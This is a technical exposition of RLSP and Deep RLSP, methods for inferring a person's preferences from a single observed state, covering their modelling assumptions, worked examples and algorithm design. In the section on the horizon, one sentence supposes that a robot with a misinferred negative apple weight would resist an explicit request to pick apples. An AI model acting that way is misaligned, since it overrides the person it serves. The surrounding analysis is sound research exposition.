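RLSP assumes that a single Boltzmann-rational person with fixed preferences produced the observed state. It also requires the dynamics, features and start state, which Shah and colleagues supplied in their main tests. A robot in a real home would have to guess most of this. Some wrong guesses only weaken the inference, but others give a reward weight the wrong sign.

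### Changes that happen anyway

A model of the world's dynamics lets the robot separate what Alice did from what would have happened without her, such as dust settling on her vase. Shah describes a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but whose model doesn't include dust accumulating by itself. This robot infers that Alice actively wants her vase to be dusty.

A one-step example shows the size of the error. Suppose that just before the robot arrives, Alice takes one of five actions, and the vase ends up dusty unless she wipes it. With a weight d on a dusty vase, the correct likelihood is

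p(dusty | d) = 4e^d / (4e^d + 1)

Another robot thinks that vases stay clean unless somebody deliberately puts dust on them. By its reckoning, only one of the five actions leads to a dusty vase, so it uses e^d / (e^d + 4) instead. With a standard normal prior, the best estimate of d is 0.17 under the correct dynamics and 0.67 under the wrong ones. (The first figure isn't zero because an Alice who hated dust would probably have wiped the vase.)

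A robot that doesn't know the world's dynamics could still look for patterns. If a house contains many intact vases and no broken ones, the robot could try to keep vases intact. But Shah points out that the same rule might lead it to stop people from putting warning signs near cliffs, because most cliffs don't have any. A robot that knows the dynamics can tell the two cases apart, because vases in a busy house tend to break unless people take care, whereas a cliff has no sign until somebody puts one up.

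Shah is not very worried about this requirement, because dynamics are facts about the world that don't depend on anyone's values, and he expects powerful AI systems to understand them well. This is a good answer for dust and gravity, but it is less convincing for facts about a particular household, such as whether a cleaner comes on Tuesdays, which also affect what Alice must have done herself. Shah and colleagues add that a robot can't learn dynamics from one observed state. They suggest that it could learn them while acting and revise the inferred preferences as its model improves. In the meantime, it would act on preferences inferred from a poor model.

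The likelihood also uses the dynamics twice, to determine what happens after each action and, through the soft value equations, what Alice expects to happen. This assumes that her expectations match the true dynamics, which economists call rational expectations and Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption. Suppose Alice loves her vase but believes that it is made of rubber. She makes one trip past it and chooses at random between two equally long routes, one of which breaks it. If she takes that route, a robot that assumes she knew the vase would break infers a weight of +0.40 on broken vases.

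*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, says that choices reveal what people value only relative to the dynamics, their options and their information. If the model leaves out something that affected the choice, its effect can end up in the learned reward. When researchers know the reward, they can sometimes infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred what they believed about their serves. A robot that knows neither Alice's reward nor her beliefs can't separate the two by looking at one broken vase.

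Even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, RLSP would not infer preferences that people satisfy without effort. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but it is there in spite of what they do, so RLSP would not infer that they care. Shah adds that the method might even infer a preference for more carbon dioxide. Shah and colleagues consider this problem minor for household robots but say it may become important for more capable systems.

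### Features and the reward for changing nothing

With dynamics but no restriction on the reward, the inference has a perfect and useless answer. Lindner and colleagues considered having a neural network learn the reward straight from the observed state, and concluded that it would probably learn something like

R(s) = 1 if s = s_0, and 0 otherwise

If Alice can reach s_0 reliably, scaling up this reward makes s_0 almost certain, so no other reward can fit the observation much better. But this reward gives the same score to a room where the vase has moved an inch and a room that has burned down.

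A prior helps little. Suppose Alice chooses once among 50 end states, and the robot has a separate weight for each, with a standard normal prior. The best estimate is 0.95 for the observed state and −0.02 for every other state. Full demonstrations have a similar problem. Rawat and Rust note that if the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the model fits any behaviour perfectly.

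Features prevent this by making different states share weights. If the robot has one weight for broken vases, whatever it learns from this room applies to every state with a broken vase. Lindner and colleagues argue that a single state doesn't contain enough information to both construct the features and weigh them, so the features have to come from another source.

Shah is unsure whether good features are more like facts or more like values. There seem to be natural ways of describing the world, which a powerful AI system would probably find, but they may seem natural only because people use them. If features are facts, a good model of the world will supply them, as it supplies the dynamics. If they are partly values, a designer who lists "broken vases" as a feature has already told the robot some of what Alice cares about, and the robot has less left to infer than the experiments suggest.

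The gridworlds give the second view a little support. Lindner and colleagues point out that the doors there are particular squares, and nothing marks them as important to a system that learns its own features. The designers made the doors features because they knew where Alice was going. This evidence is limited, though, because a real door is easier to pick out.

Leaving out one feature can be as harmful as having no features. Suppose a carpet lies on the safe route past the vase, and the robot has a feature for carpets but none for vases. After two trips, it finds the vase intact. The only explanation available in its model is a preference for carpets, so with a standard normal prior it gives them a weight of 0.67. In a room where the vase stands on the carpet, the robot then has a reason to walk over the carpet. Nothing in the original room would have exposed the mistake, because a preference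 for carpets explains the intact vase reasonably well.

### Where Alice started

Since a real robot usually won't know the start state, Shah and colleagues repeated their tests with a uniform distribution over all possible start states. The weights changed as follows:

| World | Effect of an unknown start | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vase room | smaller penalty on broken vases; carpet weight falls from slightly positive to just below zero | many more pasts are possible, and in many of them Alice has no chance to break the vase or doesn't cross a carpet |
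| Toy train | smaller penalty on broken vases; slightly larger one on a broken train | Alice may have started nearer the train, with more chances to break it |
| Apples | smaller reward for apples in the basket | one or two apples may have been there already |
| Batteries | slightly smaller penalty on batteries; almost no weight on the train losing charge | the missing battery may have been gone already |
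| Far-away vase | the robot now avoids the vase | Alice may have started at the purple door, where the shortest way to the black door breaks the vase |

The robot still did what Alice wanted in the apple and battery worlds. Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP is quite robust to an unknown start state, and that designers don't need to choose the prior over start states very carefully.

In the two-trip example, uncertainty about where Alice started can strengthen or weaken the inference. An intact vase favoured a caring Alice over an indifferent one by 2.4 to 1 when the routes were equally long, but by only 1.07 to 1 when the breaking route was a long detour. If Alice's start determines which case applies, a robot that considers both equally likely averages the likelihoods and gets 1.4 to 1. This is stronger evidence than the robot would have if it knew the breaking route was a long detour,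 but weaker than if it knew the routes were equally long.

The robot therefore spares the far-away vase partly by luck. It avoids the vase because of trips that Alice might have made but didn't, and it would have stepped around an old newspaper in the same spot for the same reason. The inference is reasonable given what the robot knows, but it protects any object in the way, whether or not the object is valuable.

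A uniform prior over starting states would probably also cause more problems in a real home. Almost every possible arrangement of a kitchen's contents is disordered, so a robot that considered all of them equally likely at the start would infer that Alice had arranged everything it sees, including shelves that the previous tenant put up and she never liked. This problem hardly arises in the gridworlds, where only a few objects can vary.

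Lindner and colleagues went further and let Deep RLSP ignore the start state. In their example, Alice is leaving San Francisco airport, and the robot should infer a different flight depending on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo. Deep RLSP cannot use that information, but it works when the start state is unknown. Ignoring the start state risks a trivial explanation, in which the start state equals the observed state and Alice did nothing. Lindner and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, but they warn that some applications may need information about the start state to rule it out.

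### How long Alice has been there

The horizon T is the number of steps Alice had in which to change things. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong T by running RLSP with various assumed values while keeping the robot's own time to act fixed. They used the uniform prior over start states because, with a known start, RLSP often detects that Alice could not have got from s_-T to s_0 in the assumed number of steps.

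The robot performed worse when the assumed horizon was too short. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, they could have served many different goals, so even knowing exactly what she did leaves the robot uncertain about her reward.

With an overlong horizon, RLSP still inferred correctly what the robot should not do, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice was careful. But it became worse at inferring tasks. If Alice collected only two apples in 100 steps, she can't have cared much about apples, because she could have collected many more. RLSP failed in the battery world for a different reason. The observed state shows that Alice put the battery in the train two steps earlier, so with a horizon of 100, she must have waited until step 98, which hardly any reward function makes likely.

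A simplified apple world shows how much the reward inferred for a task can depend on T. At each step, Alice either picks an apple, which is worth w to her, or does something else. The robot finds two apples. With a standard normal prior, its best estimate of w is 0.67 if it assumes two steps, zero for four, −0.90 for ten and −2.95 for 100. An indifferent Alice would have picked about 50 apples in 100 steps, so a robot that finds only two concludes that she avoids picking them. An intact vase, by contrast, supports the same conclusion at every horizon, though the strength of the evidence changes.

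This asymmetry fits a more general theoretical finding in Shah's dissertation that a final state is particularly well suited to showing what a robot should leave alone, which is also what people are most likely to forget to specify.

Shah and colleagues say that when T is wrong, performance falls gradually to what the specified reward alone would achieve, so RLSP doesn't hurt. The apple world is a weak test of this claim because Alice gives no instruction there. In the simplified version, a robot with a weight of −2.95 would resist an explicit request to pick apples. Shah and colleagues caution that the robustness may be specific to their gridworlds. People often make long plans with many sub-goals, and a robot that assumes too short a past may see only part of such a plan and infer a bad reward. The researchers did not know how serious this problem would be.

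Deep RLSP depends less on T. Once it ignores the start state, T no longer has to match the time between the start and the observation, and Lindner and colleagues say that the exact value of T matters little. But the robot then gives up any knowledge of how long Alice has lived there. That knowledge made an intact vase much more informative after ten trips than after two.

### A life that ends when the robot arrives

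RLSP also assumes, mistakenly according to Shah, that Alice plans for an episode that ends exactly when somebody switches the robot on. The soft value equations count nothing after that moment, time 0, so the model treats the observed state as the one she was working towards, even though she will go on living in the room.

Shah's example is a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house. It sees a room full of boxes and may infer that she wants boxes in her living space, when she only packed them for the move. Suppose a boxed-up room is worth −1 to Alice today, but packing saves her 3 units of trouble tomorrow. Packing is then worth 2 to her in total, and she packs with probability 0.88. RLSP ignores tomorrow, so with a standard normal prior it infers a weight of +0.40 on boxes. If the robot knew about the move and included the 3 units, its estimate would be +0.05, which is close to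 zero.

The same assumption explains why the modelled Alice is less careful on her second trip past the vase than on her first, although a real Alice would have to live with a broken vase after either trip.

Shah says there was no good reason for this choice. He and his colleagues had followed maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where the assumption is more reasonable because a demonstration usually ends. They noticed the problem when the work was nearly finished, and since the finite version worked well enough, they didn't redo everything with an infinite horizon. With an infinite horizon, the modelled Alice would have a reason to care about the future, but the robot still wouldn't know that she is about to move. It would misread the boxes unless its model included moving house as something people do.

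### More than one person, and wishes that change

RLSP attributes everything in the room to one person. Shah lists this among the reasons not to run it on the real world, where billions of people with different preferences act at once. Lindner and colleagues say the same of Deep RLSP and add that people also constrain one another. If Bob closes every window that Alice opens, a robot that knows only about Alice will infer from the closed windows that she likes them closed. Lindner and colleagues expect such settings to require new algorithms.

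Modelling both people would only partly help. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies how to infer the reward of one player who responds to another. When the learner sees only one fixed pair of policies, it may be unable to recover the reward, or even to predict how the player would respond to someone who behaved differently. This matters for a household robot because Alice's habits developed around Bob's, and the robot needs to know what she would want once it has taken over some of his chores.

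RLSP also assumes that preferences stay the same. Shah acknowledges an objection he associates with the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that human values are underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation. Objects can remain after the preferences that explain them have changed. A cot in the spare room is good evidence that somebody once needed one, but the child may now be ten. Video recordings would show that nobody had used it for years, but the observed state contains only the cot.

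### Habits, clumsiness and learning

Besides allowing for mistakes, the Boltzmann rule assumes that an indifferent Alice picks a route afresh on every trip. Much of the evidence in the vase example comes from this assumption. If she instead kept to her first route out of habit, the intact vase could favour a caring Alice by at most 2 to 1, however many trips she made.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) contains a proof based on the same problem. In its setup, a person is still finding out what is best, and an observer watches every action and tries to infer the reward. One version assumes only that the person has "no regret", meaning that their average loss per step, compared with the best choice in hindsight, shrinks to zero over time. Somebody who always takes the first action has no regret whether that action is much better than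 the rest or all actions are equally good. The observer cannot distinguish the two cases, however long they watch, so they can learn the best action but not how much better it is. Similarly, even a complete recording of Alice always going round the vase would not show that she cares about it, unless the robot also assumes that she would sometimes have done otherwise.

In the other version, the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule from estimates of the reward that improve over time. The observer can then recover the reward by counting how often the person takes each action and turning the frequencies back into values:

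R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions) + a constant

Here p(a) is the share of steps on which the person took action a, and β is again the person's reliability. If the person's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. The bound applies only once the person has tried every action, and it is weak if the person rarely took one of them. With several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues weight the errors by how often the person visited each state, because rarely visited states provide little data.

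A robot that sees only s_0 cannot count how often a person takes each action. It would also struggle to account for the person's learning, because irreversible mistakes stay visible while later improvement may leave no trace. Suppose Alice cares about the vase but learns that it is fragile only when she breaks it on her first trip. A recording would show her carefully avoiding all other vases from then on. From a single state with one broken vase after two trips, RLSP would infer a weight of +0.29, as if she preferred the vase broken.

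People are also clumsier in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting the reliability number β vary by state. Alice might be reliable in an empty room and unreliable in a narrow hall with her arms full. Lerner completed few of the planned experiments, so this remains a proposal. It would be hard to use with a single observed state because the model multiplies reliability by reward, so an Alice who cares five times as much but is a fifth as reliable behaves in the same way. Lerner separates the two by comparing several people who share a goal but differ in skill, and notes that data from one person would not be enough. A robot that finds a broken vase in the hall therefore can't tell whether Alice didn't care about it or had her arms full.

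### What a full record of behaviour would settle

Even unlimited demonstrations do not fully determine a reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour without further restrictions determines the reward only up to reward shaping. RLSP removes much of this ambiguity because its rewards depend only on the state, whereas shaping usually makes the reward depend on where an action leads. Rawat and Rust report a proof that, if the dynamics are deterministic, a method that learns state-only rewards from demonstrations can recover them up to a constant.

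That proof concerns a learner with enough data to match the person's behaviour. In a room with 50 states and five actions, a policy that doesn't change over time contains 200 independent probabilities, four for each state. That would normally be plenty to determine a few weights on vases, carpets and doors. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* uses a similar count to show that, in its setting, the weights can't be recovered if there are more of them than the number of the responding player's actions minus one.

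The observed state is only one draw from the distribution over end states, and even the whole distribution might not be enough to determine the reward. In the two-trip example with a carpet on the safe route, the vase ends up either intact or broken, so a single probability describes the distribution. If the robot knew that the vase survives with probability 0.61, it still couldn't tell whether Alice dislikes broken vases (θ = −1) and doesn't care about carpets, or doesn't care about vases and has a weight of 1.27 on carpets, because both fit equally well.

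Rawat and Rust describe a result that a person's rewards can be identified up to a constant if the learner observes them in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics. A household robot could look at two of Alice's rooms. If the carpet in the second room lies on the route that would break the vase, a liking for carpets can't explain why the vase there is intact. But the theorem assumes that the learner knows her policy in both environments. The robot would see only one state of each room, so it would gain evidence about her rewards with no guarantee of identifying them.

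More recordings also reduce random error. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that for linear rewards the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The error measure gives little importance to combinations of weights that barely affect behaviour, so the result does not guarantee that more recordings would resolve an ambiguity like the one between carpets and vases. RLSP uses only the end of a single trajectory, and observing the same room again the next day would not provide a second, independent trajectory.

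More data cannot correct a wrong model of the person. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee still holds when no reward in the model explains the behaviour, but the estimate approaches the best fit, which may not be what the person wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that in a maximum-entropy model with no restrictions on the reward, any policy that gives every action a positive probability can be explained by some reward. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model of the person is right. A single state is even less likely to reveal a wrong model, because RLSP will produce weights from almost any state that Alice could have reached.

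Shah compared RLSP with applying inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of many people over months or years. He expects the recordings to do significantly better, even if RLSP could look much further back with the same resources. They contain far more data, and he considers RLSP much more fragile, because slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the set of possible actions lead to large errors in the inferred reward. He guesses that learning from large-scale recordings is less fragile, but thinks that simply maximising either reward would turn out badly. RLSP's reward could still be safer to maximise, even though it captures less of what people care about, because it tends to favour keeping things as they are.

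## Simulating backwards with learned models

The exact algorithm, RLSP, stores numbers for every state at every time step, which is impossible if the states are continuous. For example, the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, has a state of 17 numbers for the positions and speeds of its body and joints. Dividing each number into only ten ranges would produce 10^17 states, far too many for RLSP to process. In such a world, an algorithm can only estimate the sum over pasts by sampling some of them.

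### Learning from a summary of a path

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski proposed an exact method, which works only for short paths, and two estimates based on sampling. Both estimates apply to any summary of a person's path. An observer may have only a summary because, for instance, a sensor was blocked or somebody removed the details to protect privacy. For RLSP, the summary is the last state.

The Monte Carlo estimate replaces the exact sum over all possible paths with N paths τ_1, …, τ_N, simulated with the policy for θ:

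L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ_n P(summary | τ_n)

If each path has only one possible summary, the estimate is the share of simulated paths that match the observation. In the two-trip vase example at θ = −1, Alice would leave the vase intact in about 610 of 1,000 simulated paths, so the estimate would be close to the exact value of 0.61. This method needs a simulator but no formula for the dynamics, and the reward doesn't have to be linear.

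Approximate Bayesian computation also accepts near misses. It measures the discrepancy d between simulated and observed summaries, and estimates

L_ε(θ) = P(d ≤ ε | θ)

If Alice's commute took 30 minutes and ε is two minutes, every simulated commute of 28 to 32 minutes counts as a match. A larger ε makes matches more common but the likelihood less precise. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fit a smooth curve to the discrepancies at the values of θ they have tried, which predicts the average discrepancy for any θ, and set ε to the curve's minimum. The method therefore always favours some values of θ, even if none of them reproduces the observation well.

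On small grids, both approximations recovered the reward weights about as accurately as the exact method. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also applied approximate Bayesian computation to records of people looking for an item in a drop-down menu, using only the time each search took and whether the item was there. With the best-fitting parameters, simulated searches took 980 milliseconds on average when the item was present, compared with 970 for the real users. But the simulated users made 3.1 eye movements per search, compared with 2.2 for the real users. The eye movements are a useful check because they were not used in the fit, and they show that a model can closely match a summary of behavior while getting the steps that produced it wrong.

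### Why waiting for a match fails

Many simulated commutes will come close to an observed duration because it is a single number. The state of a room or a robot consists of many numbers, and a simulated past has to match all of them. In a continuous world, the probability of an exact match is usually zero. Suppose that each of a simulated half-cheetah's 17 numbers independently has a one in ten chance of ending up close enough to its observed value. All 17 will then match about once in 10^17 runs. Joints don't move independently, so the real figure would be less extreme. But even if we loosened the tolerance until each number matched half the time, the same calculation would give only one match in about 131,000 runs, and we would learn little about the observed state from such loose matches.

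Choosing a tolerance also means deciding which differences matter. If the discrepancy adds up how far each object is from its observed position, a cushion that has moved a metre counts for more than a vase that has cracked where it stood. The designer of the discrepancy therefore has to judge what matters in Alice's room, which the method was supposed to infer.

Forward sampling is slow even in small worlds. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that inferred a person's goal from a snapshot by simulating paths and discarding those that missed the observed state. That earlier method used more than 300,000 simulated paths per goal on a 7-by-7 grid. In a harder task, where the observer must infer which word someone was spelling from an unfinished stack of letter blocks, sometimes none of 1,000 simulated paths matched the observed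 stack.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest adding a small constant, such as 1/N, to each estimated likelihood so that it is never zero. This helps if a few observations in a large set have no match. A robot with a single observation and no matches would get the same likelihood, 1/N, for every θ, so it would learn nothing about θ.

### Sampling the past one step at a time

Lindner and colleagues avoid the search for matches by starting at the observed state and sampling backwards, so every sampled past ends in the right place. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a past given s_0 is

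p(a_-1 | s_0) × p(s_-1 | a_-1, s_0) × p(a_-2 | s_-1, a_-1, s_0) × …

The Markov property simplifies the later factors. Once the robot knows that the vase was already broken after Alice's first trip, what she did on her second trip reveals nothing more about the first. Each factor therefore depends only on the step just after it:

p(past | s_0, θ) = Π_t p(a_t | s_{t+1}, θ) p(s_t | a_t, s_{t+1}, θ), for t from −T to −1

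The first factor is the inverse policy, which predicts the action that led to a given state. The second is the inverse environment dynamics, which predicts the state in which Alice took that action. Alternating between the two produces a past of any length.

Suppose the robot finds a broken vase after two trips, and θ = 0. Two of the three equally likely pasts end with a trip on the breaking route, so the inverse policy samples that route with probability 2/3. The vase was then equally likely to have been intact or broken before that trip, so the inverse environment dynamics samples each state with probability 1/2. If the inverse policy samples the safe route, the vase must have been broken already. One more step back gives each of the three pasts its correct probability of 1/3.

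The factorisation assumes that Alice chooses each action from the present state alone. If she repeats her first route out of habit, her second trip reveals something about her first, and the later steps no longer drop out. *AI in a vat* (2025) studies models of environments whose actions come from outside, and it requires a stricter condition for running them backwards. Given the next state and the action just before it, no other action, earlier or later, may carry information about the previous state. The vase room violates this condition because knowing that Alice's first trip was safe tells us that the vase was intact before her second. Deep RLSP doesn't need the stricter condition because it samples the actions as it goes back instead of taking the whole sequence as given.

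Bayes' rule shows what the two inverse models depend on:

p(s_t, a_t | s_{t+1}) = p(s_t) π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) / p(s_{t+1})

The right-hand side includes Alice's policy and the probability that she was in state s_t, and both depend on her reward. At θ = −1, she is usually careful on her first trip, so if the vase is broken and she took the breaking route on her last trip, the probability that it was intact before that trip rises from 0.50 to 0.73. In principle, then, the inverse environment dynamics should change whenever θ does, although the name suggests they are fixed.

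Deep RLSP keeps the network that predicts the previous state fixed. This does little harm if only one previous state could have led to the present one by the given action, and Lindner and colleagues suspect that this is nearly true of their simulated robots. It isn't true of a broken vase, which looks the same whether it broke a minute ago or last week. The network also returns a single previous state, so it could not represent an even chance that the vase was intact or already broken.

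### Backward counts minus forward counts

RLSP's exact gradient is an average over the pasts that end in s_0. Deep RLSP estimates it in three steps. It simulates backwards from s_0 and adds up the features along each run. It then simulates forwards for T steps from the start states that those runs reached, using the policy for the current θ, and adds up the features again. Finally, it subtracts:

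gradient ≈ average backward feature counts − average forward feature counts

The backward runs estimate what Alice did, and the forward runs show what she would do from the same starting points if θ were her reward. Only the backward runs have to end in s_0. When the two averages agree, the gradient is zero and θ stops changing.

For example, suppose the vase is intact but the current guess is that Alice mildly wants it broken (θ = +1). A broken vase never mends, so the vase is intact throughout every backward run and the backward count of broken vases is zero. The forward runs also start with an intact vase, but the modelled Alice usually breaks it, giving an average count of 1.74 over two trips. The gradient is −1.74, so the weight on broken vases falls. At θ = 0, the forward average is 1.25 and the gradient is −1.25, which matches the exact algorithm. With 200 forward runs, as Lindner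 and colleagues used, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.06.

Leaving out the correction for chance outcomes can bias the estimator's result, as the risky route example showed. Computing the correction would require the feature counts Alice could expect from each possible result of each action, which would take many more forward simulations at every step of every backward run. In a nearly deterministic simulator, each action has one almost certain result, so leaving out the correction changes little.

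The published algorithm also has no prior on θ, so when the vase is intact, the result depends on when the program stops. Lindner and colleagues multiply each gradient by 0.01 and make at most about 100 updates. In the two-trip example, these settings would leave the weight on broken vases at about −0.9, and a longer run would push it lower. The small steps and the cap on updates limit the weights much as a prior would, but less explicitly.

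### The algorithm in order

Deep RLSP begins with a set of recorded interactions with the environment, which need not come from a person. Lindner and colleagues mostly used runs of random actions. In the pendulum-balancing task, random actions let the pendulum fall so quickly that the inverse model never learned what a balanced pendulum looks like, so they added runs by an expert policy. The training data for this task therefore already contained examples of the behaviour to be inferred.

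The algorithm trains four models:

| Model | What it predicts | Training data | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature encoder | 30 features of a state | 100 random runs | once, at the start |
| Inverse environment dynamics | the previous state, from the present state and the last action | 1,000 random runs | once, at the start |
| Policy | the next action | practice in the simulator with the current θ as reward | before every update of θ |
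| Inverse policy | the last action, from the present state | stored states, with actions from the current policy and next states from the simulator | before every update of θ |

The encoder is one of two networks in a variational autoencoder. It turns a state into a list of features, and the other network, the decoder, reconstructs the state from them. The networks learn to reconstruct states accurately, so the training data needs no labels.

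The inverse environment dynamics model works on the original state, not on the learned features. It predicts the difference between the previous state and the current one, which worked better than predicting the previous state directly. During training, Lindner and colleagues add a little noise to its inputs and targets to make it more robust. They also clip its outputs to the range of values in the training data, so that a bad prediction can't move a joint far outside the positions in that data.

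The algorithm then sets the horizon T to 1 and starts its main loop. It trains the policy first, because the inverse policy depends on it. Lindner and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. It maximises reward plus the entropy of the policy, which suits a Boltzmann-rational Alice. Soft actor-critic learns one policy for all times, whereas the soft value equations give a different one for each step, so the modelled Alice no longer gets more careless as the moment of observation approaches.

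Next, the algorithm updates the inverse policy. Several different actions may have led to the same state, so the network outputs a mixture of five bell-shaped distributions over actions. With all four models ready, the algorithm runs 200 simulations in each direction, computes the gradient and changes θ. It then repeats the loop, starting with a new policy for the new θ. If the robot observes several independent states, the algorithm averages their gradients.

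The horizon grows by one step when the gradient becomes small, or after ten updates at the same length, until it reaches 10. At T = 1, the algorithm only has to account for Alice's last action. Short runs accumulate fewer errors and their feature counts vary less, so backward and forward runs are easier to match. Lindner and colleagues found this gradual increase crucial for good performance.

The simulated runs also go into a replay buffer, which stores transitions for later training. Because a learned model generates the backward runs, they may contain physically impossible steps. Before storing a step from s to s′ by action a, the algorithm therefore sets the simulator to s, performs a, and replaces s′ with the resulting state. This prevents the other models from learning false physics, but s may still be a state that no real past would have passed through.

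### Why the reward stays linear

Deep RLSP could in principle replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network that computes the reward directly from the state, but such a network could reward s_0 and nothing else. A network the size of the feature encoder has more than half a million parameters, which a single state can't determine, whereas a weighted sum of 30 features has only 30 weights to determine.

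A reward that is linear in the learned features can still depend on combinations of the joint positions and speeds, because the features are nonlinear functions of them. Lindner and colleagues say that the encoder has more features than the state has numbers, so it doesn't compress the state. It rewrites the state in a form that may suit a linear reward better.

But training on reconstruction favours features that vary a lot in the recorded runs, which may not be the ones Alice cares about. If nobody breaks a vase in those runs, the encoder isn't trained to represent broken vases, and no later update of θ can add them. If a vase breaks but takes up only a small part of the scene, the encoder may leave it out and still reconstruct the rest well.

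The encoder also relies on the state containing everything relevant. For worlds that are partly hidden, Lindner and colleagues suggest a recurrent state-space model, which combines a series of observations into an internal, or latent, state and predicts how that state changes. Deep RLSP could then simulate backwards and forwards through latent states. This would be a problem for a robot that has just been switched on, because it has only one observation.

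### Forgetting where the past began

The formula for the inverse models contains p(s_t), which depends on where Alice started. To preserve the information about her starting point, the algorithm would have to train both models only on runs of exactly T steps from likely start states. Lindner and colleagues instead train them on varied data, so the models learn from the kinds of states the algorithm will use them on. This avoids a common cause of failure in learned models.

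The drawback is that "nothing happened" becomes a possible explanation for the observed state. Suppose the robot finds a broken vase, and the inverse models always predict that it was broken at the start. The forward runs then also start with a broken vase, which stays broken, so the backward and forward feature counts are equal and the gradient is zero. When the robot was told that the vase had started intact, the same observation gave a gradient of +0.42. If the gradient is zero for every feature, the algorithm stops with a reward that does not explain the observed state.

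This did not happen in the published experiments, probably in part because the states in them include speeds. A cheetah in mid-stride can't have been in the same position a moment earlier, so standing still doesn't explain the observed state. Most things in a room are at rest, and "it was always like that" explains their state well. The risk may therefore be greater in homes, which motivated the method, than in the simulations used to test it.

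In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues try to use knowledge of the start state. They draw a state from the known distribution of start states and weight each backward run by the cosine similarity between that state and the run's own start state. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The weighting made no difference in the gridworlds and little difference for the simulated robots.

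Similarity is also a crude substitute for probability. Suppose that two numbers describe a state. The first is 1 because Alice is at the door, and the second is 1 if the vase is broken and 0 if it is intact. The two possible states have a similarity of 0.71, so a past that starts with a broken vase would keep 71% of its weight even if the robot were certain that the vase had started intact.

Chandra and colleagues show how to weight backward samples correctly, using a technique from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera to its source. At each step, their method chooses a previous state, preferring likely ones, and multiplies the sample's weight by the true probability of the step divided by the probability of choosing that state. It decides at random whether to go back another step and adjusts the weight for that choice, so it needs no fixed horizon. When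 it stops, it multiplies the weight by the probability that the person started in the state it reached.

The vase example shows the weights at work. The vase is broken after two trips, θ = 0, and the sampler chooses evenly whenever two previous states are possible. For simplicity, it always goes back exactly two steps:

| Vase before, between and after the trips | Chance of sampling | Weight from the steps | Probability of the start | Contribution |
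|---|---|---|---|---|
| broken, broken, broken | 1/4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| intact, broken, broken | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| intact, intact, broken | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The contributions add up to 0.75, the exact likelihood of a broken vase. The past in which nothing changed gets no weight because the robot knows the vase started intact.

When both methods used ten samples per goal, this one came much closer to the converged answer than forward sampling. In the letter-block task, its estimated probabilities were 0.36 away from the converged ones on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.99 for forward sampling. However, it infers which of a list of goals a person is pursuing by evaluating each goal in turn, so it doesn't directly give a set of reward weights.

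These weights would also be hard to add to Deep RLSP because they require the true probability of each sampled step. In a nearly deterministic simulator, a previous state that is wrong by even a millimetre leads to a slightly different next state, so the probability of reaching the intended one is zero. Almost every sample would then have a weight of zero. The method would need to tolerate some error, which would again raise the question of which differences matter.

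### Variants that failed

Lindner and colleagues list several versions of Deep RLSP that did not work on the simulated robots. In one, they tried to learn a latent state and its dynamics together using a recurrent state-space model, but existing models of this kind were too brittle. Deep RLSP found a reward and a policy that worked inside the learned model but not in the actual environment. The same thing happened when they kept the ordinary states and learned only the forward dynamics. Both versions probably failed because a policy trained inside a learned model can come to rely on the model's mistakes.

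Lindner and colleagues tried horizons of up to 30 steps and got worse results with longer ones. The backward runs seemed reasonable to them for about ten steps and then increasingly wrong, which they attribute to compounding errors. If every step back made the existing error 20% larger, it would grow about sixfold in ten steps and more than 200-fold in thirty. Friction probably makes simulating backwards harder than simulating forwards, because it brings a fast joint and a slow one to nearly the same speed, and the model then has to recover the large original difference from the tiny one that remains.

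In the standard half-cheetah environment, a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so ten steps cover half a second. That is long enough to explain how a robot got into a pose, but Alice's reasons for putting a vase on a shelf would date from much earlier.

Retraining the encoder and the inverse environment dynamics on data from the replay buffer didn't help either, and in some cases made performance much worse. When the encoder changes, the weights in θ apply to different features, and the other models have to adapt to the new inputs. Predicting several possible previous states, with a network like the one used for actions, also brought no improvement, probably because the simulated robots rarely have more than one.

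The version that worked learns its features, its policy and both inverse models, but still needs a simulator of the environment. The simulator trains the policy, provides the forward runs, labels the data for the inverse policy and corrects the replay buffer. It must also be able to start from any state the algorithm requests, which isn't possible in a real room. Deep RLSP removes the need to list all states and to design features by hand, but it still assumes that the robot knows how the world works. In a plain-language account, Lindner and colleagues say that their simple approach to learning the features and inverse models is unlikely to work in much bigger environments or on real robots, though they expect advances in learned world models to help.

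### Newer models that generate pasts

Learned models have improved since 2021, and several now run backwards, but apparently nobody has used them to infer what a person wants. The work closest in structure to Deep RLSP is *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (2023), which also trains a reverse policy and a separate reverse dynamics model. It uses them to produce varied training examples for a robot that already has a goal.

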